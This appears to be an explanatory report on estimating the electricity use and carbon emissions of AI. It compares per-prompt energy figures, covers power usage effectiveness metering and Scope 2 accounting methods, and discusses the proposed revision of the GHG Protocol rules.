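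Critics object to what a single typical prompt leaves out. The Decoder, a news site about AI, called Google's comparison with nine seconds of television "classic PR", because the environmental impact comes from billions of prompts a day. Mytton considers the median reasonable but wants Google to publish the upper percentiles and the energy per token (a word or a piece of one). Without them, outsiders can't see how much energy demanding prompts use or adjust for the length of an answer. He also notes that Google never defines "prompt" precisely and that the study covers only text, although many people now use chatbots with images and files. The study also leaves out Google's other AI products, such as the AI summaries in its search engine, and it is unclear whether it covers data centres that other companies run for Google.

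The objection about the mean matters most when estimating total energy use, because multiplying a median by the number of prompts gives the wrong total whenever the distribution is skewed. In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) simulated six kinds of requests, from general chat to difficult problem-solving, on four model designs based on published open models. Median energy use was 0.297 Wh per request and the mean was 0.797 Wh, or 2.7 times as much. The most demanding tenth of requests used 58% of the energy. These results depend on the mix of tasks, which they chose for illustration.

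The Microsoft estimate implies a smaller ratio of mean to median. Oviedo and colleagues give a median of 0.31 Wh for an ordinary query to a large model and a total of 0.73 gigawatt-hours for a billion of these queries, or 0.73 Wh each. Dividing by their 1.31 factor for idle capacity and networks leaves a mean of about 0.56 Wh, which is 1.8 times the median. Neither ratio can convert Google's figure into a mean, because Google's median is already partly an average. Google would have to publish either the mean or the total energy and number of prompts.

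### Other figures for one answer

For two years, the usual estimate of the energy used by a ChatGPT request was about 3 Wh. The researcher Alex de Vries published it in 2023, based on hardware specifications and assumptions about the model and its use. Oviedo and colleagues now class it as outdated because it assumed that the servers did not process requests in batches. Google's data suggest, however, that 3 Wh may have been reasonable at the time. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy of the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which would put the May 2024 median at about 8 Wh. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of machines. Some of the fall could also reflect ordinary prompts moving to smaller models, because of how they define the median.

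In 2025 the research group Epoch AI re-estimated the energy of a ChatGPT request at 0.3 Wh. It assumed a newer model, GPT-4o, with about 100 billion parameters active at a time, running on H100s and producing 500 tokens. A few months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that the average query uses "about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not explain what the figure includes, how OpenAI obtained it, or whether "average" means the mean or the median.

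Academic and industry benchmarks have the opposite strengths. They document their method, but they run open models on test machines. Two of them reach very different results for the same model:

- AI Energy Score gives models star ratings. Hugging Face explains that the stars depend on GPU energy and that text models compete only against others in their size class. To keep the comparison simple, the testers process one request at a time.
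- ML.ENERGY also measures GPU energy but imitates a busy commercial service, with many requests in each batch.

Oviedo and colleagues list both benchmarks' results for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The AI Energy Score result was 1.72 Wh per query, about 40 times the ML.ENERGY result of 0.04 Wh. Both benchmarks used H100s, stored the model's parameters as 16-bit numbers and counted mainly the GPUs' energy, so the system boundary can explain almost none of the gap. Batching probably explains most of it, though the prompts and serving software also differed. Elsworth and colleagues compared two measurements of the same model and found only a sixfold gap, so the size of the gap depends heavily on each benchmark's version and settings.

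A journalist or analyst who has only a GPU energy figure still has to estimate the energy used within the wider boundary. MIT Technology Review, in its 2025 investigation of AI's energy use, doubled the GPU energy from ML.ENERGY to account for everything else. Doubling would overshoot on Google's fleet, where the measured factor is 1.72, but it could be about right in a less efficient building. The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which estimates the energy of closed models from tests of similar open ones, uses a PUE of 1.45 as the American average. Multiplying Google's ratio of server to accelerator energy, about 1.43, by that PUE gives 2.07 before any allowance for idle machines.

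Companies have published few new figures. Earth911's *Your AI carbon footprint what every query really costs*, which covers the situation around March 2026, lists only OpenAI and Google as having disclosed the energy used per query. It names Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity, Apple and Microsoft (for Copilot) among those that had not. Mistral has published emissions and water use per answer in a life-cycle study, but not energy use. Garland and Heneghan list Microsoft's figure of 0.31 Wh beside those from OpenAI and Google, but it comes from a simulation of open models, so it is not specific to Copilot.

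### TokWatt

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database from October 2026, is the most systematic attempt to make these figures comparable. It contains 134 published estimates from 13 sources, 132 of them with a usable energy value. Each entry records the functional unit and has five flags showing whether the estimate includes accelerators, host, idle capacity, building overhead and hardware manufacturing. Each flag is marked yes, approximate, partial, no or unknown.

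According to the flags, 127 of the 132 values include energy used by the accelerators, 112 include the host and 94 include the building. Only Google's 0.24 Wh fully includes idle capacity; 17 others include it partly or approximately, and none of the 132 includes manufacturing.

Bahi then converts the estimates to a common boundary of server plus building, leaving out idle capacity and manufacturing. The formula is

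converted energy = f × published energy,

where f is

- 1.72 if the estimate counts accelerators but not the host
- 1.13 if it counts the host but not the building
- 1 in all other cases.

The 1.72 comes from Google's measurement, and 1.13 is the median of four PUE values for large operators. The last case covers estimates that already use the common boundary or a wider one, MIT Technology Review's doubled figures, and estimates with no stated boundary, such as Altman's.

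For each task, Bahi selects a set of comparable estimates and takes their median as a reference value. The set for a short chat answer, for example, includes only the default models of large assistants and generic estimates for the biggest models. The table gives the main results.

| Task | Reference value (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Estimates in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 |
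| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3 |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 3 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 3 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |
| One coding-agent session | 321 | 41–1,200 | 2 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 2 |

A reasoning answer includes the long intermediate working that some models generate before their final reply. Nine of the ten estimates behind the energy value for a reasoning answer come from one modelling study, which also supplies 91 of the database's 134 entries.

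The agent figures are the weakest. They come from two analysts, Simon Couch and Zeke Hausfather, who counted the tokens in their own coding sessions and multiplied them by estimated energy per token. An agent rereads its growing record of the task at every step, but caching can avoid much of the repeated computation by storing earlier results. Couch assumes 1,950 Wh per million tokens of output, 390 per million tokens of new input and 39 per million tokens reread from the cache. At those rates, an agent that reread two million cached tokens during a task would use 78 Wh on rereading alone. No provider has disclosed how much energy cached tokens use. Hausfather assumes between 1% and 25% of the energy used for new input, and this spread accounts for most of the range in the table.

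Bahi's factor of 1.72 does not match the boundary it is supposed to produce. It is the ratio of Google's full figure to its accelerator part, and the full figure includes idle machines, which the common boundary excludes. Without the idle share, the accelerators, host and overhead make up 58%, 25% and 8% of Google's total, so the factor should be

(58 + 25 + 8) / 58 ≈ 1.57.

The paper does not address this. Bahi explains how 1.72 was derived and notes elsewhere that the common boundary excludes idle capacity, which accounts for 10% of Google's figure, but does not connect the two points. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh has the same problem in the database. It keeps a factor of 1 because its boundary is wider than the common one, but excluding idle machines would lower it to about 0.22 Wh.

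The error has little practical effect. Only Google's 0.10 Wh estimate and two from ML.ENERGY use the factor, and each would be 9% lower with 1.57. Bahi also tested the reference values with a factor of 2, with other PUE values and with no conversion. The short-answer value stayed at 0.34 Wh in every test. Among the seven tasks tested, the largest change was 12%, for video and text classification.

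Bahi explains that the reference values hardly move because the median usually falls on an estimate that already has the common boundary. The short-answer value is stable for a less reassuring reason. Its median falls on Altman's 0.34 Wh, one of only five entries in the database with no stated boundary. Boundary corrections don't change this value because nobody outside OpenAI knows what correction Altman's figure needs.

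Bahi also checked the conversion against Google's pair of figures. Multiplying 0.10 Wh by 1.72 gives 0.17 Wh, well below the higher figure of 0.24 Wh. Bahi rightly attributes the remaining gap to the more efficient data centres behind the lower figure. Changing the boundary of an estimate can't correct for how busy the machines were, so a converted benchmark result will still be too low for a real service if the test machines were busier than the service's, and too high if they were less busy.

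### Boundary against task

After conversion to the common boundary, the database's 33 estimates for a short chat answer still differ by a factor of 100, from 0.032 Wh for a small model with eight billion parameters to 3.3 Wh in de Vries's early calculation. Differences in the model, the date and the assumptions about batching explain far more of this range than the boundary does. The estimates therefore do not support Bahi's claim that most of the hundredfold spread in published per-answer figures comes from differences in boundary and functional unit.

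The boundary matters more when the other differences between estimates are small. Five estimates for the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a typical large commercial service, range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh. That is a factor of 1.8, about the same as the 1.72 ratio between Google's full boundary and its accelerators alone. If Altman's 0.34 Wh covers only the accelerators, Google's proportions would put the full energy of a ChatGPT query at about 0.58 Wh, higher than any of the five estimates. If it covers everything, the average query uses 0.34 Wh. It is therefore impossible to rank ChatGPT against Gemini on the published numbers, even if users ask the two assistants similar questions.

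The choice of system boundary hardly matters when comparing tasks. In TokWatt's reference values, a reasoning answer uses 14 times as much energy as a short one, and a coding-agent task uses about 440 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the amount of text. In the ML.ENERGY results that Oviedo and colleagues list, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote 31 times as many tokens per answer as Llama 3.1 405B and used 35 times as much GPU energy, although this comparison is between different models on different chips.

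TokWatt's value for an agent task, 150 Wh, is 1,500 times Google's lowest figure for a prompt, 0.10 Wh. The system boundary accounts for a factor of about 1.7, and Google's choice of data centres for a factor of 1.4. The remaining factor of roughly 600 comes from the task, along with differences in the models and in how analysts estimated their energy use. The uncertainty in the agent figure alone, from 60 to 290 Wh, spans a factor of almost five, which is larger than the effect of the boundary in Google's measurement.

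## From the server to the building

A data centre uses more electricity than its servers do. Fans, pumps and chillers remove the servers' heat, and transformers and backup batteries lose some of the power that passes through them. Analysts rarely have readings for all this equipment, so they usually multiply the servers' energy by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE). The Green Grid, an industry group, introduced this ratio in 2007, and some governments now require operators to report it. The formula is

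PUE = total energy of the data centre / energy of its IT equipment.

Suppose the servers, storage and network equipment at a site draw 20 megawatts (MW). Cooling takes another 3 MW, and lighting and electrical losses take 1 MW. The site draws 24 MW, so its PUE is 24 / 20 = 1.2, and the building uses another 0.2 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour the IT equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean the building itself used no energy.

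The international standard for PUE is ISO/IEC 30134-2. Its second edition, *Information technology* (2026), defines PUE over twelve continuous months. If the example site ran steadily all year, its IT equipment would use 175 gigawatt-hours (GWh) and the whole site would use 210 GWh.

### Where the meters sit

The total usually comes from the electricity company's meter. A site that buys chilled water must also add the electricity the supplier used to cool it. If the supplier's figure is unknown, ISO/IEC prescribe 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each kilowatt-hour of heat removed. A supplier in one of their worked examples needs only 0.2, so the default could double the reported cooling energy.

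The IT meter can go in three places, which correspond to three categories of PUE:

- Category 1: at the output of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the equipment that keeps servers running through a power cut.
- Category 2: at the output of the distribution units that feed the racks.
- Category 3: at the IT equipment itself, for example in a rack's power strip.

Some power is lost between the UPS and the servers, and a category 1 meter counts this loss as IT energy. If the loss is 0.4 MW at the example site, category 3 gives a PUE of 1.20 and category 1 gives 24 / 20.4 = 1.18. An analyst who multiplied a reading from the rack by the category 1 value would estimate the site's total power at 23.5 MW instead of 24 MW. This error is small, but it matters more at an efficient site, where the overhead is also small, and ISO/IEC recommend category 2 or 3 for any PUE of 1.15 or lower. Amazon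 Web Services meters at the intermediate level, category 2, according to its *Power Usage Effectiveness (PUE) Methodology* (2024).

### Design, season and site

Some published PUE values are forecasts. AWS's *Georgia Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a "design PUE" of 1.08 for the company's data centres in the state and a global average of 1.14. The Georgia figure comes from design targets and the global one from meter readings, so the gap doesn't show that the Georgia sites run more efficiently.

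Measured PUE changes with the weather. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* lists quarterly PUE for each of its campuses. The Storey County, Nevada, campus went from 1.09 in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.22 in the third, and its value for the twelve months to September was 1.15. It was probably higher in the hottest hours. Annual PUE is the right figure for a year's electricity use, but a grid planner needs the peak-hour value. For 100 MW of IT load, even the difference between 1.15 and 1.22 is 7 MW.

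PUE also differs between campuses. In the twelve months to March 2026, Google's campuses ranged from 1.04 in Lancaster, Ohio, to 1.15 in Storey County. Two newer campuses without a full year of data had higher quarterly values, 1.26 in London and 1.22 in Mesa, Arizona. London's value was probably high because the building was still filling up, so the fixed losses of the whole site were spread over few servers. The value covers January to March, so hot weather can't explain it.

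Fleet averages tend to leave out new and rented buildings. Google includes its large data centres "once they reach stable operations", and Microsoft includes only those that it fully owns and that have run for twelve months. A fast-growing company may well have put many of its latest AI chips in the buildings left out.

### Current values

Google's fleet averaged a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.09 over the twelve months to March 2026. Amazon's *AWS Cloud* reports 1.14 for 2025, and Microsoft reports 1.17 for the year to June 2025, up from 1.16 the year before.

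The usual industry benchmark for PUE comes from Uptime Institute, a company that advises and certifies data centres. Its *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.52 from 644 responses. The average fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 by 2014 but has moved little since, partly because old buildings stay in use. A small, old server room counts as much in this average as a huge new campus. *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (Uptime Institute, 2026) reports that weighting the sites by capacity lowers the average to 1.36. The weighted average is better for estimating an industry's total electricity use.

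Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory modelled American data centres in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They estimate an average PUE in 2024 of 1.145 for facilities serving AI equipment and 1.45 for all data centres. Applying the national average to the servers in a typical AI facility would overestimate the facility's electricity use by 27%.

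The table shows what each value would mean for 100 MW of IT load running all year, which uses 876 GWh excluding the building's overhead.

| Data centres | Period | PUE | Total electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google fleet | Year to March 2026 | 1.09 | 955 GWh |
| AWS fleet | 2025 | 1.14 | 999 GWh |
| US AI facilities (modelled) | 2024 | 1.145 | 1,003 GWh |
| Microsoft fleet | Year to June 2025 | 1.17 | 1,025 GWh |
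| Uptime survey, weighted by capacity | 2026 | 1.36 | 1,191 GWh |
| All US data centres (modelled) | 2024 | 1.45 | 1,270 GWh |
| Uptime survey, average per site | 2026 | 1.52 | 1,332 GWh |

The same servers would need 39% more electricity at a PUE of 1.52 than at 1.09. Companies often express such gaps as differences in overhead alone, which makes them look larger. Google says it uses about 84% less overhead energy than an industry average with a PUE of 1.56. That is correct, but the saving in total electricity is 30%.

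ISO/IEC forbid using PUE to compare different data centres, because climate, backup equipment and server load affect it. Amazon nevertheless compares its own PUE of 1.14 with an estimated public-cloud average of 1.25. Donnellan and colleagues consider PUE useful for following one site over time or spotting trends in large samples, but not for comparing a few dissimilar buildings.

### Fans, pumps and liquid cooling

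PUE depends on separating computing from cooling, but some cooling equipment is built into the servers and racks. Newkirk and colleagues note that the metered power of an H100 server includes its 12 fan modules, and ISO/IEC's rules also count fans and pumps inside racks as IT load.

Replacing these fans with liquid cooling can therefore save energy but make PUE worse. Suppose fans inside the servers use 2 MW of the example site's 20 MW IT load. The operator installs liquid cooling, which cuts fan power to 0.2 MW but adds 0.6 MW for pumps, and power use in the rest of the building stays the same.

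| Arrangement | IT load | Rest of building | Total | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans in the servers | 20.0 MW | 4.0 MW | 24.0 MW | 1.20 |
| Liquid cooling, pumps outside the racks | 18.2 MW | 4.6 MW | 22.8 MW | 1.25 |
| Liquid cooling, pumps inside the racks | 18.8 MW | 4.0 MW | 22.8 MW | 1.21 |

Total power falls by 5% in both liquid-cooled versions, yet PUE rises in both. It also differs between them, although they use the same amount of electricity. (In practice, liquid cooling often reduces the building's own cooling load too, which would lower PUE.)

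At very efficient sites, classifying a machine as IT or as cooling equipment can change the PUE considerably. The cooling cabinets beside Meta's GB200 racks use about 3% as much power as the servers. ISO/IEC count equipment "inside cabinets, frames and racks" as IT, but it is debatable whether that covers a separate cabinet of pumps. At a site with a PUE of 1.10, reclassifying these cabinets as IT would lower the figure to 1.07 without saving any electricity.

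### Idle servers, tenants and generators

An idle server's power draw still counts as IT load. Suppose half of the example site's 4 MW of overhead is fixed and the other half is proportional to the IT load. Switching off 5 MW of idle servers would cut the overhead to 3.5 MW and the total from 24 to 18.5 MW. But PUE would rise from 1.20 to 1.23, so an operator judged only on PUE would have a reason to leave the servers on.

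Servers could use much of their electricity while idle, and PUE would not show this. Smith and colleagues assume that by 2030 the servers answering users' requests will run at 20% of their computing capacity on average, and that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. Their model treats partial use as a mixture of working and idling. On these assumptions, even if working servers drew their full rated power, idling would use 16 units of electricity for every 20 used for work, or 44% of the total. Smith and colleagues had little measured data on utilisation, and some industry experts told them that idle power might reach 50% of the rating where fast responses matter.

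A company that rents space in a shared data centre can meter its own racks but depends on the landlord for the building's total. Equinix, a large landlord, gives its customers calculated PUE values through an online tool, but a site-wide average may not be accurate for a tenant whose liquid-cooled AI racks share the building with older equipment. If a data centre shares its chillers with unrelated offices and nobody meters the two separately, ISO/IEC do not allow a PUE, only a substitute such as "partial PUE" for part of the system.

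Landlords may also have higher PUE values than companies that design both their servers and their buildings. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a white paper presented on energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, attributes this to control, because landlords have to cool whatever their tenants install. AWS, which designs its own servers and buildings, paid for the research, although the researchers say they kept full editorial independence. They also note that cooling with water often lowers PUE, so a low value may mean greater strain on a local water supply.

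Finally, PUE counts energy only from the site's meter onward. Getting 24 MW to the example site over power lines that lose 5% would take 25.3 MW at the power station. If the site generated its own electricity from gas at 40% efficiency, it would burn 60 MW of fuel. Its PUE would be 1.2 in both cases, because ISO/IEC count a generator's electrical output, not its fuel. In Energy Star's *Data Center Metrics Task Force Recommendations V2*, an American task force preferred to calculate PUE from source energy, which includes the fuel burned at power stations.

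### Useful work per unit of energy

Engineers have proposed several complements to PUE. One of them, total-power usage effectiveness (TUE), divides the site's energy by the energy that reaches the computing components, so server fans and losses in the servers' power supplies count as overhead. If 17 MW reaches the components in the fan example, switching to liquid cooling lowers TUE from 1.41 to 1.34, regardless of where the pumps are. TUE fixes the problem with the fans, but it still counts the energy used by idle chips as computing energy.

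The Green Grid's data centre energy productivity goes further and divides useful work by total energy. The operator has to define useful work, and for AI every obvious candidate has a flaw:

- Operations (FLOP) are easy to count, but a failed training run performs as many as a successful one. A better algorithm that needs half the operations would appear to produce half the work.
- Tokens reward long answers. DeepSeek-R1's much longer answers make it look almost as efficient per token as Llama 3.1 405B in the ML.ENERGY results, although it used far more GPU energy per answer. Whether the extra text was worth having depends on the question.
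- Completed tasks are closest to what users want. Somebody has to decide whether each task succeeded, however, and how many translated emails equal one repaired computer program.

A score for a data centre that both trains models and serves users would need to weight these outputs against each other. Energy per completed task is still a sensible measure for comparing two systems on the same tasks, but it is much harder to turn into a single score for a building.

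### When the building matters

In a modern AI facility run by a large cloud company, the building usually adds modestly to the servers' energy use. The fleet averages above add 9 to 17%, and assuming a PUE of 1.15 for any of the three fleets would give an error of less than 6%. By comparison, counting a whole server's measured draw in heavy training, instead of just the rated power of its H100s, adds about 40%. In Google's study of Gemini prompts, building overhead accounted for 0.02 of the 0.24 watt-hours. The choice of grid can matter far more, since emissions per kilowatt-hour vary several-fold between countries.

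The same assumption would be too low for a hot climate or an inefficient building. AWS's *India Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives measured average PUEs of 1.40 for Mumbai and 1.43 for Hyderabad in 2025. In Hyderabad, the building therefore adds about as much to an H100's electricity use as the rest of the server does, and using 1.15 would miss a fifth of the site's electricity. The survey average of 1.52 is typical of the older and smaller sites where a university or an ordinary company might keep its own AI servers. Using 1.15 at such a site would miss almost a quarter.

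## From electricity to emissions

An emissions figure for AI usually starts from an energy figure. The basic formula is

emissions = energy × emission factor,

where the emission factor is the amount of greenhouse gas that power stations release for each unit of electricity. The example site in the previous section uses 210 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. On a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilowatt-hour, this would cause 84,000 tonnes of emissions. A meter can settle how much energy the site used, but the emission factor depends on several accounting choices, and one of them can reduce the result to zero.

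### Choices inside the emission factor

Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards that sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what a company's own equipment emits, such as the exhaust from its diesel generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heat and cooling that the company buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions from its supply chain and from the use of its products, including emissions from manufacturing its chips.

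The Protocol has two methods for calculating Scope 2 emissions. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grid where a company operates, and the market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company chooses to buy (GHG Protocol, *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary*, 2026). A company can sign a contract with a wind farm, or buy only the certificates that the wind farm receives for its output. Either way, the market-based method lets it count that electricity as emission-free, even if its data centre stands beside a coal plant. Since 2015 the Protocol has required companies to report the location-based result and, wherever contract information exists, the market-based result.

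Companies usually match certificates to their electricity use over a whole year, regardless of the time of day when the electricity was generated or used. Suppose a data centre draws a steady 10 megawatts, or 240 megawatt-hours a day, and its owner buys the same amount each day from a solar farm that produces all of it in eight hours. Annual matching counts all of the data centre's electricity as solar, but hourly matching counts only the 80 megawatt-hours it uses during those eight hours. The other two thirds must come from another source.

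Analysts also have to choose between an average and a marginal emission factor. If a grid gets half its electricity from wind and half from gas plants that emit 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, its average factor is 200 grams. When a new data centre starts up, wind output doesn't rise, so the gas plants supply the extra electricity and the marginal factor is 400 grams. Over several years the marginal factor could change, because the new demand may lead somebody to build more wind farms or gas plants. In slides for a working group, GHG Protocol staff listed how to weight existing and new plants as an open question. Average factors suit yearly accounts because customers' shares add up to the grid's total emissions. A marginal factor is more useful for deciding whether or where to build a data centre.

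The last choice is whether to count only emissions from burning fuel at the power station or also those from supplying the fuel. A gas turbine that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity burns about 180 grams of methane per kilowatt-hour and emits about 500 grams of CO2. If another 3.6 grams of methane, or 2% of the amount burned (an illustrative rate), leaks between the well and the power station, it adds the equivalent of about 110 grams of CO2, because methane warms the climate about 30 times as much as the same mass of CO2 over a century. This raises the turbine's emissions by more than a fifth. Companies report these supply emissions under Scope 3, so a Scope 2 figure leaves them out.

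Even an ordinary location-based average depends on the area it covers. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) estimates the emissions of 403 very large American data centres between May 2024 and April 2025. The total was more than 52 million tons of CO2, more than Denmark emits in a year, according to the Associated Press report in The Energy Mix's *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (2026). The carbon intensity of the data centres' electricity was about 560 grams per kilowatt-hour, 52% above the national average of 369 grams. Applying the national average to these sites would therefore underestimate their emissions by about a third.

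The figure of 560 grams per kilowatt-hour may be too high, though. Guidi and colleagues also found that fossil fuels supplied almost 60% of the electricity, so each fossil-fuelled kilowatt-hour would have to emit more than 900 grams. A typical coal plant emits around 1,000 grams and a typical gas plant less than half of that, so the two findings can both be right only if most of the fossil electricity came from coal.

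### Google's prompt in grams

Google is the only large AI company to have published both an energy figure for a prompt and the factors needed to convert it to emissions. For 2024, Elsworth and colleagues give a location-based average of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour across Google's data centres. Clean energy purchases reduce this by 251 grams, to a market-based factor of 94. The table applies both factors to Google's wide and narrow energy figures for the median Gemini prompt.

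| Energy figure | Market-based | Location-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 Wh (accelerators, most efficient data centres) | 0.009 g | 0.035 g |
| 0.24 Wh (full boundary, whole fleet) | 0.023 g | 0.083 g |

The highest result is almost nine times the lowest. The choice of emission factor accounts for a factor of 3.7 and the choice of energy figure for a factor of 2.4. Part of the 2.4 comes from which data centres were selected rather than from the system boundary.

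Google's headline figure of 0.03 grams per prompt consists of the 0.023 grams in the table and 0.010 grams for Scope 1 emissions and hardware manufacture. With the location-based factor, the total would have been 0.093 grams, almost three times as much. Elsworth and colleagues also published a figure of 0.016 grams for emissions from electricity under their narrow approach, which doesn't match the 0.009 grams in the table. The 0.016 grams corresponds to 0.17 Wh, the energy of all the parts in the most efficient data centres, so they seem to have narrowed the boundary for energy but not for emissions.

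Both factors are annual averages for the whole company, so they assign the same 94 or 345 grams per kilowatt-hour to a prompt answered at night on a coal-heavy grid and one answered at noon beside a solar farm. *GreenPassport* (Lu, 2026) proposes calculating emissions for each request from the site that handled it. In one of its comparisons, a request causes emissions of 0.122 grams at a data centre in the central United States and 0.015 grams at one in western China, but the Chinese site is hypothetical and is assumed to have clean electricity. Under the proposal, a provider could call a request "green" only with time-stamped records, proof that the clean power could reach the site, and checks that nobody else had claimed it. Annual grid data would support only a rough estimate.

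### The 44-fold fall

Elsworth and colleagues reported that emissions per median prompt fell 44-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Most of this came from a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt. Google's market-based emissions factor also fell, from 135 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, so electricity emissions per prompt fell 47-fold. Emissions from hardware and Scope 1 fell 36-fold, which brings the overall reduction to 44-fold.

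The location-based factor fell only slightly in the same period, from 366 to 345 grams. If Google had used it, both the electricity emissions and the total would have fallen about 35-fold. Clean-energy contracts and, to a small extent, cleaner grids therefore explain why the published reduction is 44-fold rather than 33-fold. The choice of method affects the level of Google's emissions much more than the trend, since the reduction is very large under either one.

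The timing is also approximate. Google publishes its factors once a year, so Elsworth and colleagues applied the 2023 factor to May 2024 and the 2024 factor to May 2025.

### Training runs with zero emissions

Meta reports both location-based and market-based emissions for its Llama models in their model cards, the documents developers publish to describe a model. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces the card's figures, lists 39.3 million GPU-hours for training the three Llama 3.1 models, with location-based emissions of 11,390 tonnes and market-based emissions of zero. For the two Llama 4 models, the card in NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* (2025) lists 7.38 million GPU-hours, with location-based emissions of 1,999 tonnes and market-based emissions of zero. The location-based total for Llama 4 is lower mainly because training took less than a fifth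 as many GPU-hours.

Meta justifies the zero by saying it has matched all its electricity use with renewable energy since 2020. The match applies to the whole company over a year, so the zero doesn't depend on which grid supplied the training run or the hours when it ran.

Outsiders can partly check the location-based figures. Meta multiplied the GPU-hours by the chip's rated power of 700 watts and adjusted for PUE. Without that adjustment, the estimate for Llama 3.1 is 27.5 GWh. Dividing the reported emissions by this energy gives 414 grams per kilowatt-hour, and the same calculation for Llama 4 gives 387. Both are plausible for American grids plus a modest building overhead, but the cards give neither the PUE nor the grid factor, so outsiders can't separate the two. On Hugging Face, mrchrisadams asked how Meta had calculated the Llama 3.1 footprint (*What is the methodology used to measure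 the carbon footprint of training*).

Meta's method also leaves out the host. If the servers drew the 970 watts per GPU that Newkirk and colleagues measured in heavy training, Llama 3.1's location-based emissions would be about 15,800 tonnes instead of 11,390. The market-based figure would still be zero because its emission factor is zero, regardless of the energy boundary or the length of the training run.

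### Where the 662% comes from

The same gap between the two methods appears in the emissions of entire companies. Internet Policy Review's *Not greenwashing, but still…* compares Microsoft's Scope 2 emissions in 2020 and 2024. The market-based figure fell by 43%, from 456,119 to 259,090 tonnes, while the location-based figure more than doubled, from 4.3 million to nearly 10 million tonnes. In 2024 the location-based figure was almost 40 times the market-based one. The article calls the location-based numbers "more accurate". They do follow the company's electricity use more closely, but they give the company no credit for a wind farm that exists only because it signed a contract.

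A widely repeated version of this criticism is that large technology companies may emit up to 662% more than they report. *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts* (Jhaveri and Palat, 2025), a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, uses this figure. It comes from an analysis the Guardian published in September 2024. According to *Do Emissions Credits Skew Sustainability Reporting?* (Crouse, 2024), the Guardian used reports by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple for 2020 to 2022 to compare the companies' location-based emissions with their official figures. TechInformed, a technology news site, adds that the analysis covered only data centres the companies own.

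The memo changes the claim by including Amazon, which the Guardian left out because its data centres are hard to separate from its warehouses. The memo's summary also applies the 662% to the companies' whole carbon footprint instead of their own data centres. The memo gives Meta's 2022 data-centre emissions as 273 tonnes by the market-based method and more than 3.8 million by the location-based one, and calls this a 19,000-fold increase, although the correct ratio is about 14,000.

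Meta's ratio also means that 662% can't be an upper limit for individual companies. It makes sense only as a combined figure for all four, whose location-based emissions were 7.62 times their official ones. The higher numbers were public, since the Guardian worked from the companies' own reports, and a Meta spokesperson pointed out that Meta's report lists both figures. The 662% is a fair measure of how far the two methods' results differed for those data centres in those years. It is not evidence that the companies broke the accounting rules, and it covers a period before most of the growth in generative AI.

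### Rewriting the Scope 2 rules

The GHG Protocol began revising its Scope 2 rules in 2022. Its proposal, which was open for comment from October 2025 to January 2026, would keep both methods but tighten the market-based one. Large organisations would have to match clean electricity to their consumption hour by hour, while smaller ones could continue to match annually. The clean electricity would also have to be plausibly deliverable to the place where the company uses it, so a data centre in Virginia could no longer count a solar farm in California. For electricity without a matching contract, companies would have to use the emission factor for power that nobody else has claimed or, if no such factor exists, a fossil-fuel factor. Existing long-term contracts would get some protection.

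OneStop ESG's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* (2026) reports that 70% of the 909 respondents who answered the question on hourly matching, the central idea, gave it little or no support, and that only 12% of companies were in favour. Companies, industry groups and consultants submitted 62% of all responses, so these percentages mostly reflect the views of those who would have to comply or advise on compliance. Academics and campaign groups were split.

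Opponents argue that the market-based method records what a company buys, so it doesn't need a physical link to the electricity the company uses. They also expect stricter rules to raise costs and discourage companies from buying clean energy at all, which would leave less money for new wind and solar farms. Many doubt that the hourly data will be available everywhere.

Supporters of hourly matching want the reported figure to reflect when and where a company uses electricity. They think it would direct money towards whatever the grid lacks, such as batteries or clean power at night, instead of more solar power at noon. Critics complain that it would make zero emissions harder to claim, and some supporters reply that it is meant to. They also note that hourly matching already works in a growing number of markets.

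The solar example above favours the supporters on accuracy, since an annual zero doesn't describe the electricity a data centre uses at night. Hourly matching is less certain to get more clean power built. A company could satisfy both new rules by buying certificates from a nearby hydroelectric dam that has run for fifty years, and nothing new would be built. Some respondents therefore want to limit claims to newer projects, which the proposal did not do.

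The Protocol's standards board seems to be trying to accommodate both sides. In an informal poll at its July 2026 meeting, a large majority supported developing two separate market-based measures, according to the minutes (GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board*, 2026). One would require matching by hour and place, and probably newer projects. The other would keep annual matching with few or no geographic limits. The board has not decided whether either would be compulsory. If it adopts both, a developer could have three emissions figures for the electricity of one training run, and readers could no longer tell from "market-based: 0" alone which rule the developer had used.

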